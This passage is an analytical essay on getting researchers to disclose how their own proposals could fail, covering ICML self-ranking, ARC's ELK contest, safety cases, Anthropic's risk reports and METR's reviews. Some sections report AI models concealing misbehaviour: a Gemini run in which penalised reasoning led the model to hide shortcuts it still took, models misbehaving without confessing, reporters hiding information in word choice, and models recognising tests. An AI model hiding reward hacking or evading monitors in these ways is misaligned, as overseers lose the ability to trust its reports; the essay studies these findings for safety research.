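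In an example from a conference policy, reviewers score four papers 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third paper above the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, so the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If the author had ranked the papers in the same order as the reviewers, the scores would have stayed the same.

Su proved that an author does best by ranking truthfully under three conditions:

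1. The author's benefit is the sum of the benefits from each paper, and each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before.
2. The author knows the true order of the papers.
3. The reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper.

Under the first condition, lying lowers the total benefit because a false ranking tends to average high and low scores together. Suppose the reviewers in the example have the order right and the benefit of each paper is its score squared. The truthful ranking gives a total benefit of 64 + 49 + 16 + 9 = 138, while the false one gives 64 + 30.25 + 30.25 + 9 = 133.5. Su argues that the condition is realistic because a very high score can turn an ordinary acceptance into a prominent talk.

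But it fails if authors only want as many papers accepted as possible. If the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 5, the truthful ranking gets two papers accepted and the false one gets three. Several statisticians and computer scientists raised this objection in a published discussion of the mechanism. They also worried that laboratory heads would favour the papers of students who were about to graduate. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that authors may learn to manipulate the system over several years.

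The second condition is also doubtful. When Rastogi and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the same two papers, the co-authors disagreed with each other 32 per cent of the time, about as often as authors disagreed with the conference's decisions. Su extended the proof to authors who know only part of the order, but that doesn't help much if an author is confident in the wrong order.

Conferences have tested the mechanism nonetheless. At ICML, another large machine learning conference, 1,342 authors ranked their papers in a 2023 experiment that had no effect on decisions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) used the rankings to adjust single review scores, which brought them closer to the same submission's other reviews. The gain was larger for authors with many papers. The average squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors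 who ranked 17 papers each.

The rankings also predicted citations. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. Authors may have promoted their favourites more, which would explain some of the difference.

ICML first let the rankings influence its process in 2026. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference compared the adjusted scores with the originals and told the senior reviewers in charge of each paper how large the gap was, but not its direction. These reviewers could then recruit another reviewer or look again at the existing reviews. Taking part was optional. Su and colleagues also started a randomised experiment there, and planned to report results later in the year.

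This is a sensible way to use self-assessment in AI safety, too. If an author gives a failure a 40 per cent chance and reviewers give it 5 per cent, a funder can ask another expert to review the proposal without changing its score. The ranking itself would be harder to adopt, because most fellowship applicants submit only one proposal. Even at ICML in 2023, only 24.3 per cent of authors had more than one paper, although 77 per cent of papers had at least one such author.

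Having authors rank the failure modes within a single proposal instead would be a mistake, because one fatal flaw can justify rejecting a proposal however mild the others are. Suppose graders rate the severity of two failure modes at 9 and 3, and the funder rejects any proposal with a flaw rated above 8. An author who falsely ranks the milder flaw as worse would bring both ratings to their average of 6, and the proposal would avoid rejection.

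### Two results from AI training

AI companies face a related problem when they want a model to report its own bad behaviour, and they can see how changing the training rewards affects its reports.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described one approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, they asked it for a separate "confession" describing how well the answer followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and had no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated could therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn more by admitting that it cheated.

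The researchers then ran tests designed to make the model misbehave. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases. That figure is low partly because the model often behaved well. A model that misbehaved in 8.8 per cent of cases and confessed to half of them would have the same figure. The researchers found that training made confessions only modestly more honest.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run with the opposite arrangement. A penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. This gave the model an incentive to stop mentioning shortcuts, whether or not it stopped taking them.

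Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for how the model's use of shortcuts changed during training. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, but features of its answers that suggested shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

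In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though Google was comparing small training runs of an unreleased model.

People differ from models in ways that limit what a funder can learn from the models. Applicants have reputations and consciences, and they can take their proposals to another funder. The models' reports were also about past actions, which a grader can sometimes check, while applicants describe failures that may never happen.

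Even so, both results are consistent with the argument for scoring the failure statement separately from the proposal, so that authors don't lose points on the proposal for admitting a weakness.

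## Comparing the author's list with what outside critics find

An author who honestly reports every weakness they know about can still miss the one that ruins the proposal. Cryptographers have a maxim, usually credited to the security expert Bruce Schneier, that anyone can design a cipher they can't break themselves. Designers attack a cipher with the same ideas they used to build it, so their failure to break it is weak evidence that it is secure. When the US government chose a new encryption standard between 1997 and 2000, it published the candidate ciphers so that anyone could attack them, including the designers of rival ciphers.

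The researcher who designed the lie-detecting probe has the same problem. Someone who thinks lying corresponds to a single direction in a model's activations will build a probe for that direction, then look for ways the probe could miss it. Somebody else is more likely to doubt that the direction exists. Organisers who want to know what an author has missed therefore need a second list, from someone who didn't design the proposal.

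### A contest built on counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may have modeled the theft, but a person watching the video still sees a diamond.

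If people train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves, a reporter that translates the information in the predictor will score the same as one that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only in the cases where the answer matters, when that person is wrong.

ARC approaches the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker looks for a counterexample, a concrete situation in which that training would produce a reporter that gives wrong answers even though the model contains the information needed to answer correctly. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because ARC wanted a method for which it couldn't think of any counterexample. The builder then revises the method or starts again.

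ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known counterexamples and offered $5,000 for any method that handled all of them. Entrants only had to force the breaker to come up with a new counterexample, not solve the problem. A method that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC also offered intermediate prizes, including some for proposals "that come with novel counterexamples". If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entrants also had to handle.

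ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 30 proposals from 25 people earned $70,000 in the first round. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but no $50,000 prize.

The organisers grouped about 90 per cent of the entries by the counterexample that defeated them. In one group, entrants wanted to reward the reporter for answers that were useful to a second AI, since true answers should be more useful than false ones. But the reporter could tell people what they already believed while hiding information for the second AI in its choice of words. ARC thought the reporter could almost always do this, so it gave these entrants only honourable mentions.

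Other entrants blocked the trick by limiting how the reporter could phrase its answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. To break these proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide information in details nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. That was a substantial extra assumption about the world, so these entrants won prizes.

A funder could also judge safety proposals by how much a critic has to assume to break them. A probe that stops working once a developer trains against it is weaker than one that fails only if the model has also learned to recognise tests. ARC mainly advised breakers to look for cases where "you get what you train for". A critic who followed this advice would find the probe's main failure mode almost immediately, because penalising the model when the probe flags it trains the model to avoid being flagged.

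ARC was pleased with the submissions, and several contained counterexamples it hadn't seen before. But most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and the organisers wrote that they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. There may be only a few promising approaches to the problem, but the entrants had also started from the same report and list of counterexamples, which probably led them to similar ideas. A funder who recruits ten critics from one fellowship should likewise expect fewer than ten independent opinions.

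Critics make mistakes too. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. One entrant argued in the comments that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to their proposal. ARC's respondent admitted to misremembering and perhaps misunderstanding the proposal, then offered a different counterexample. Another commenter argued that training data never fully determines how a model works inside, so any solution has to assume something about the model's structure, and a critic who can suppose any structure will always win. A funder can avoid this problem by asking critics how likely their counterexamples are.

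### Whether entrants gained by naming their own counterexample

The rules encouraged entrants to criticise their own ideas. ARC accepted a vague idea if the entrant also supplied a counterexample that ruled out the whole category. Without a counterexample, the entrant had to describe the method precisely enough for ARC to know how to implement it. A new counterexample could also earn an intermediate prize.

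Entrants seeking the $5,000 prize should have had little reason to hide a flaw. That prize went to any method that needed a new counterexample to break it, and supplying the counterexample helped show that the method qualified. Entrants hoping for the top prize of $50,000 had more reason to keep quiet about a flaw, because that prize depended partly on how promising the method looked.

We can't tell whether giving counterexamples to their own proposals helped entrants, since ARC didn't report how many winners had done so or how those entries scored. Finding a counterexample didn't take very long, at least for experts. One researcher who had spent about five hours with ARC's report needed another hour to produce a proposal and a counterexample to it.

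The contest also had judges who had worked on the problem for about nine months, so they could tell a new counterexample from a familiar one. Most schemes lack this advantage, and a grader with ten minutes per proposal usually can't tell the difference.

### Safety cases and defeaters

When a system is going into use, engineers in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular purpose. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this probe catches the model's lies", which is divided into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

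Some safety cases also record defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. A defeater can attack three parts of the argument:

| Type of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The model tells unprompted lies that the probe misses |
| Undermining | The evidence | The people who labelled the test answers marked some lies as honest |
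| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The probe catches lies the model was told to tell, which may say little about other lies |

Authors probably miss undercutting defeaters most easily, because the evidence can be perfectly sound and the claim may even be true.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, who developed this approach at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested expressing confidence in a safety case as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. An author who identifies eight and eliminates five would have a confidence of five out of eight. Used as a grade, this would reward concealment, because an author who left out the three remaining defeaters would get five out of five. Hiding defeaters helps the author less if outside critics can add them to the list.

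But a safety case can list the right danger and still fail to prevent it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's scathing Nimrod Review (2009) found that those involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, which did the analysis, left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard that Haddon-Cave linked to the crash was among those left open or unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

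"Further work is required" closely resembles the future-work sentences that authors put after their limitations. The Nimrod's safety case had also nominally passed an outside check, so organisers shouldn't accept a critic's signature as evidence of scrutiny. They could ask critics which of the author's failure modes they examined and how they checked them. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents written by the people responsible for the aircraft, and wanted to call them "risk cases" to discourage writers from assuming the aircraft was safe.

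### How Anthropic's self-assessment compared with METR's

Anthropic publishes something similar about its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on whether its models might pursue harmful goals of their own. It makes eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, then lists four ways the argument could be wrong:

- Models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes.
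- Capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some bad behaviour that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find, and more harmful, than expected.

These are real defeaters, because the first contradicts the claim that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely and the second weakens the argument from experience with earlier models. The report also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, though model-generated critiques tend to resemble each other. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had disclosed but complained that it conceded objections without changing its conclusions.

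METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examines another part of the August report, on AI speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In the public report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly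 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In this case Anthropic had already recorded the doubt, but the public report was worded more firmly. An outside critic who sees only the published version can't detect the difference. A funder could let a critic read the author's working notes, but that would conflict with keeping premortem notes private, so this kind of access makes more sense for results and data than for the record of a premortem.

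METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, and identified a route to harm that the report had missed.

Another failure came to light only in August. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, over about 11 months. The company also downgraded its February verdict. An outside critic could hardly have found the filter failure by studying the February argument, because the problem was in how the company was running its systems.

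The critic may also be wrong. METR's team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but they weren't unanimous and said they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that one METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, went further than the review of the August report and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

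### What critics need from organisers

Critics should be independent of the people they criticise. ARC applied this rule to its own contest when it declined to pay board member Holden Karnofsky the $15,000 his proposals would otherwise have won. An independent critic can still have an opinion, and a funder should look for one who already doubts the proposal, because assigned devil's advocates stimulate less thought than people who really disagree.

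Internal critics can still help, since they know more about the work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk from Anthropic's models. The company released an internal review of the report alongside an independent one by METR, so readers could compare what colleagues and outsiders thought of the same argument.

An outside critic may also need the author's permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a critic who knows the author holds a veto may still soften a criticism before anyone objects. A funder can avoid this problem by commissioning the critic directly and giving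 the author no veto.

What a critic can find depends on what they have access to. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For the November work, METR interviewed staff and spent eleven weeks with data that included test scores for unreleased models and measurements from training. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. A critic of the lie-detecting probe should get the recorded activations and the fitted weights as well as the proposal, because they could then train a small model against the probe, which could settle an argument that would otherwise last months.

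However, a critic who starts from the author's argument will mostly check the steps the author thought of. To produce a useful second list, the critic should read the description of the method, write down how it could fail, and only then read the author's failure statement.

Authors should have to reply to outside criticism. METR (2026) published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what the exchange had changed. It expected Anthropic to revise the report along the lines the update anticipated. In a smaller scheme, the author could answer each serious criticism by changing the plan, narrowing the claim or explaining why the critic is wrong. Organisers shouldn't treat a rebuttal as evasive, since ARC's contest showed that a critic can misread a proposal.

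Organisers should also decide what they will publish before the work begins. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, gives its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say where redactions mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust. Brinsa quotes METR as calling this "much more than would be ideal".

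Most grant proposals contain few secrets of this kind. A funder could publish the critic's list and the author's reply after making its decision, leaving out only details that would help someone cause harm.

### Paying outsiders instead of authors

Software companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who find security flaws. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, written in the first half of 2023, considers whether the same approach would work for AI safety. It reports that ordinary bug bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money, and that the top 22 hackers on one platform had each earned more than $1 million.

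An outside critic has no grant application to protect and earns nothing by hiding a flaw. Employees who test their own company's system have a conflict of interest. One expert whom Rethink Priorities interviewed thought avoiding such incentives was among the greatest benefits of bounties.

Receiving many criticisms doesn't guarantee that any are new, however. In 2022 OpenAI invited the public to report problems with ChatGPT's answers. It received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that the contest had produced more examples of known problems but no new failure modes. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and would in future require each entrant to submit several examples of one underlying problem. That requirement would also help with safety proposals, since a critic who can show the same failure in several situations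 has probably understood its cause.

Today's bounty programmes pay for a narrower range of failures than you might expect from their names. Google offers up to $20,000 for some flaws in its AI products but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content. OpenAI opened a public safety bounty in July 2025 and by 2026 had rewarded six reports, with recent payments averaging $250, the minimum. It may have rewarded so few because its systems have few flaws that outsiders can find, or because few people know about the programme. It could also be applying its rules too strictly, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it accepts and rejects.

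OpenAI also wants a problem to recur in at least half of attempts. Critics object that someone trying to build a weapon needs only one attempt to succeed. A funder that pays researchers to identify failure modes should accept rare ones if they would be serious, and should publish examples of what it has accepted and rejected.

An author already knows the assumptions behind an untested safety proposal and can describe a weakness in an hour or two. An outsider may need a day just to understand the method, but has no reason to leave out the worst flaw. It is therefore cheaper to ask the author first and then pay outsiders for serious failure modes the author didn't list.

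This also makes authors more candid. In the earlier model of an author's choice, disclosing a weakness was the better option, even without a bonus, once critics had more than a 30 per cent chance of finding it if the author hid it. If critics search independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding the weakness, the chance that at least one finds it is 27 per cent with three critics (1 − 0.9³) and 34 per cent with four.

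A bounty for failure modes missing from the author's list can also backfire. If a funder pays outsiders £2,000 for each one, an author could omit a weakness, tell a friend about it and share the money. The funder could remove this temptation by paying the author £2,000 for listing the same weakness. The author might then add a flaw to the proposal just to admit it, so the payment has to be small compared with the grant money a flawed proposal would lose.

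### Estimating what both lists missed

Comparing the two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many failure modes are on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

Suppose the probe's author lists 8 failure modes. A critic who hasn't seen the list names 10, of which 4 are also on the author's list. The critic has found half of the author's failure modes. If the critic found half of all the others too, then 10 is half of the total, which must be 20. In general, for lists of length *n*₁ and *n*₂ with *m* items in common, the estimate is

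*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = (8 × 10) / 4 = 20

The two lists contain 8 + 10 − 4 = 14 different failure modes, so about 6 remain unseen.

With lists this short, a single disputed match changes the answer a great deal:

| Failure modes on both lists | Estimated total | Different ones found | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.7 | 15 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 13 | 3 |

Two items should count as a match only if they share a mechanism, the same rule that applies when a model compares the lists. Matching too generously lowers the estimate and makes the proposal look better understood than it is, so two people should match the items separately.

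A more serious problem is that some failure modes are easier to think of than others. Suppose the probe has 30 failure modes, of which 10 are obvious and 20 are obscure. The author finds 60 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones, or 8 in total. The critic finds 80 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones, or 10 in total. On average, 5 will be on both lists, because both people mostly find the obvious ones. The formula then estimates that there are 16 failure modes and that 3 are unseen, but 17 are actually unseen.

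The two people in this example found the same things easy, and neither copied from the other. John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a similar pattern in a software experiment published in 1986. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. AI safety researchers who have read the same papers probably share blind spots too, so an organiser should treat 6 unseen failure modes as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

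The estimate can also be too high if the critic reads the author's list first and tries not to repeat it, because the lists will then overlap less than they should. This is another reason for the critic to write their list before seeing the author's. If the lists don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero.

It would be unfair to score an individual author on such an unstable number. The calculation also treats every failure mode as equally important, and if organisers count only those that would destroy the main claim, most lists will have just one or two items. They can get a steadier figure by pooling results across a cohort. If authors name 60 serious failure modes across 40 proposals, critics name 70, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 140. The authors would then have found at most about 43 per cent of the serious failure modes in their own proposals, and at least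 40 would be on neither list.

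## Testing whether the scheme improves research

Failure statements can get better without the research improving. To test whether a scheme works, an organiser therefore has to measure something other than the statements, and compare researchers who faced the scheme with similar researchers who didn't.

### What would count as success

The quickest thing to measure is whether authors make substantive changes to their plans. The researcher proposing the lie-detecting probe might add an experiment, narrow the main claim, or decide in advance which result would make the team stop. Judges can compare the plan before and after. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) made a similar comparison of trial reports before and after peer review. A promise to "remain mindful of generalisation" shouldn't count, because it won't change what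 anyone does. Some changes make a plan worse, such as dropping a good experiment because it could embarrass the author, so judges should record whether each change makes the project more or less likely to show whether the method works.

Organisers can also check whether authors foresaw the failures that happened. Researchers have done this in hospitals, where teams list possible failures using failure mode and effects analysis. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared such lists for two antibiotics with the hospital's incident reports. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of the 22 incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, an ordinary kind of failure. The teams' probability scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each problem. At a British radiotherapy centre, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine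 risk assessment* found that the local analysis had included 25 of 38 incidents.

The share of failures foreseen can be misleading, though, because authors may prevent the ones they foresee. Suppose a project would fail in ten ways if nothing changed, and its author foresees six of them. If the author does nothing, all ten failures happen and the share foreseen is 60 per cent. If the author prevents four of the six, only six failures happen, two of them foreseen, and the share drops to 33 per cent even though the research is better. Organisers should therefore report the number of failures as well.

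Another sign of success would be that teams stop weak projects earlier. If the probe misses most unprompted lies in week two but the team keeps refining it until week ten, the team has spent eight weeks on a claim its own results had already undermined. Organisers could add up such weeks across a cohort. They should also have an outside panel review the stopped projects, since a focus on failure could scare people into abandoning good ideas.

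Finally, readers might judge the proposals' claims more accurately. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, tested something close to this in medicine. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one of 30 abstracts with or without a short limitations section, then asked how confident they were in the results on a scale from 0 to 10. Average confidence was 4.4 with the section and 4.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was probably large enough to detect a drop of one point.

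These readers were experts who weren't very confident to begin with, and the limitations sections had a median of only 27 words. A longer account of one serious failure mode might have more effect. But as with premortems, lower confidence isn't an improvement in itself. A better test would be to give readers old safety proposals whose test results the organisers already know, show the failure statements to a random half of the readers, and ask everyone to forecast the results. If the statements help, the readers who saw them should have better Brier scores.

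Funding decisions are a poor measure of the scheme's success, because a proposal could improve a great deal without a grant panel ranking it any higher. The Innovation Growth Lab lists an experiment in which all the grant panellists saw the applicants' CVs, but half saw the full proposals and half saw only one-paragraph summaries. Withholding the full text had no detectable effect on how they ranked the proposals.

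### Research-plan scores at MATS

The closest evidence from AI safety comes from MATS, the fellowship whose research-plan assignment includes a question about failure modes. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* examines whether fellows with higher plan scores got better mentor ratings and published more afterwards. It is part of an unsigned set of analyses of MATS's anonymised records, dated 10 May 2026. The set was meant to help design selection for the autumn 2026 cohort.

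The analysis uses rank correlation, which compares the order of people on two measures and ignores the size of the gaps between them. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five fellows come first to fifth on their plans, and their mentors place them third, fourth, first, second and fifth. If *d* is the difference between a fellow's two ranks and *n* is the number of fellows, the usual formula gives

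*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 16) / (5 × 24) = 0.2

The results for three successive MATS cohorts were as follows:

| Cohort | Fellows with mentor ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Correlation with having published | Correlation with number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

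If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.23 means that in a random pair of fellows, the one with the better plan score also has the better mentor rating about 58 per cent of the time. For a correlation of 0.06, the figure is 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The correlations with publications are all too close to zero to mean much, though the analysis describes them as "generally positive". The ninth cohort also had little time to publish.

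The apparent decline from 0.23 to 0.06 may be due to chance. With 72 people, a measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to 0.44. The rubric also changed between cohorts. The ninth cohort's version was the most ambitious, and the analysis suggests that it may measure something mentors value less than how well a fellow carries out research, such as whether the project would reduce risk from AI.

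There are other reasons to expect weak correlations. MATS had already selected these fellows from a much larger pool, so probably few of their plans were hopeless, and small grading errors can reorder plans of similar quality. Mentors' ratings are also hard to predict. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that features of fellows' applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation, depending on the cohort. It attributes much of the rest to what happens after selection, such as how well a fellow fits with the mentor and the project.

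The mentors' ratings are a limited measure of good research. Mentors rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, but not whether a fellow anticipated what went wrong. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in these ratings. It describes this as a halo effect, where mentors who think well of a fellow tend to rate them highly on everything.

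The two scores may not be independent either. In the cohort before these three, MATS warned scholars that the plan could affect their mentor's rating. If that continued, some of the correlation may come from mentors being impressed by the plan itself.

None of this is strong evidence about graded self-criticism. The scores cover the whole plan, so a fellow could score well despite a poor answer about failure modes. Even a correlation of 0.9 wouldn't show that grading helped, because good researchers might simply write good plans. The analysis recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function" that makes fellows do thinking they might otherwise put off. That is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with fellows who didn't have to write a plan.

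### No trial of graded self-criticism

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned grant applicants or authors to describe how their own work could fail, whether or not the descriptions were graded. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 experiments in working peer-review systems, published between 1977 and 2025. They cover topics such as hiding authors' names and training or paying reviewers, but none of the studies it lists appears to test requiring self-criticism. The review isn't exhaustive, and it leaves out working papers and conference proceedings, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work.

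Boudreau finds that these experiments often changed how people behaved, such as how quickly they returned a review, but had little effect on their judgements of the research. Similarly, researchers in a trial of failure statements might fill in the form without changing their plans.

That is roughly what happened in a trial of a different kind of self-report. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) randomly split 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two halves. For one half, the journal asked authors to complete a checklist showing where the manuscript reported each item in a set of guidelines, such as how the researchers had assigned animals to groups. It handled the other half as usual.

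Hair and colleagues then assessed the accepted manuscripts, 340 from the usual process and 332 from the checklist group. No manuscript in either group followed the guidelines completely. Reporting improved on only one of the 38 items, how the animals were housed and cared for, which was described in 52 per cent of manuscripts from the usual process and 74 per cent from the checklist group.

Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so authors could claim to have reported something they hadn't. A graded failure statement might do better because someone reads it. Hair and colleagues also mention that reporting improved significantly at ten Nature journals after they made a checklist mandatory. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that enforcement may matter.

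### A trial with three groups

A fellowship or funder could test a graded question like this:

1. Every applicant submits a short research plan before hearing anything about failure modes.
2. Organisers randomly divide the applicants into three groups. One answers a failure-mode question for a grade, one answers the same question without a grade, and one is simply told to improve the plan.
3. Everyone has two weeks to submit a revised plan.
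4. Organisers remove the failure statements, and any mention of them, from the plans.
5. Two judges who don't know which group an applicant was in compare the two versions and decide whether the plan changed in substance. Each writes down the change in a sentence, and a third judge settles disagreements.

The group without a failure-mode question also needs two weeks to revise, because otherwise the extra time might explain any difference. Comparing this group with one that answers the question without being graded shows the effect of the question. Comparing the ungraded and graded groups shows the effect of adding a grade. A trial with only the no-question and graded groups couldn't separate these effects.

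The grade should also have the same consequences as in the real scheme. If the real scheme will set a pass mark for funding but the trial offers only a £50 prize, applicants in the trial will have much less reason to hedge. Organisers can keep the real stakes and still be fair by reserving the same number of places for each group.

Here are some results the trial could produce, with invented figures for the share of plans that changed:

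| No question | Ungraded question | Graded question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 45% | Authors need the grade to take the question seriously |
| 30% | 45% | 45% | The question helps, but the grade adds nothing |
| 30% | 45% | 30% | The grade leads authors to hedge instead of revising |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | Neither the question nor the grade changes the research |

If the result in the last row occurred and the graded group also wrote much better statements, the organisers would have good evidence that they were teaching people to write statements.

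Hair and colleagues had their judges practise on manuscripts with known answers until they were accurate enough, and had two people score each manuscript independently. This test should do the same. Boudreau reports that reviewers' expertise can have a large effect on their scores, so each pair of judges should get equal numbers of plans from all three groups. At the end, the judges could guess which group each plan came from. If they are right much more than a third of the time, the organisers haven't hidden the groups well enough.

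Outside critics could then list the serious failure modes that each revised plan still doesn't address. This would help show whether the changes were improvements, although it would take much more work than comparing two versions of a plan.

### How many people it would take

Suppose that 30 per cent of applicants change their plans in substance without the scheme and 45 per cent do with it. Trials usually allow a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there isn't one, and aim for an 80 per cent chance (the trial's power) of finding a real one. The number of people needed in each group is then about

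*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.3)² ≈ 160

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Two groups need 320 people, or nearly three MATS cohorts of 120. Three groups need 480, or four cohorts. Comparing every pair of the three groups while keeping the overall risk of a false finding at 5 per cent requires about 213 people in each group, or more than five cohorts.

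Smaller effects need far larger trials. A grade might add only half as much as the question does, and detecting a rise from 30 to 37.5 per cent would take about 620 people in each group.

Judges' mistakes also make a difference between the groups harder to detect. If judges misclassify one in ten changed plans and one in ten unchanged plans, true figures of 30 and 45 per cent will look like 34 and 46 per cent. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 12, and each group needs about 258 people instead of 160. Training judges may therefore be a cheap way to make the trial stronger.

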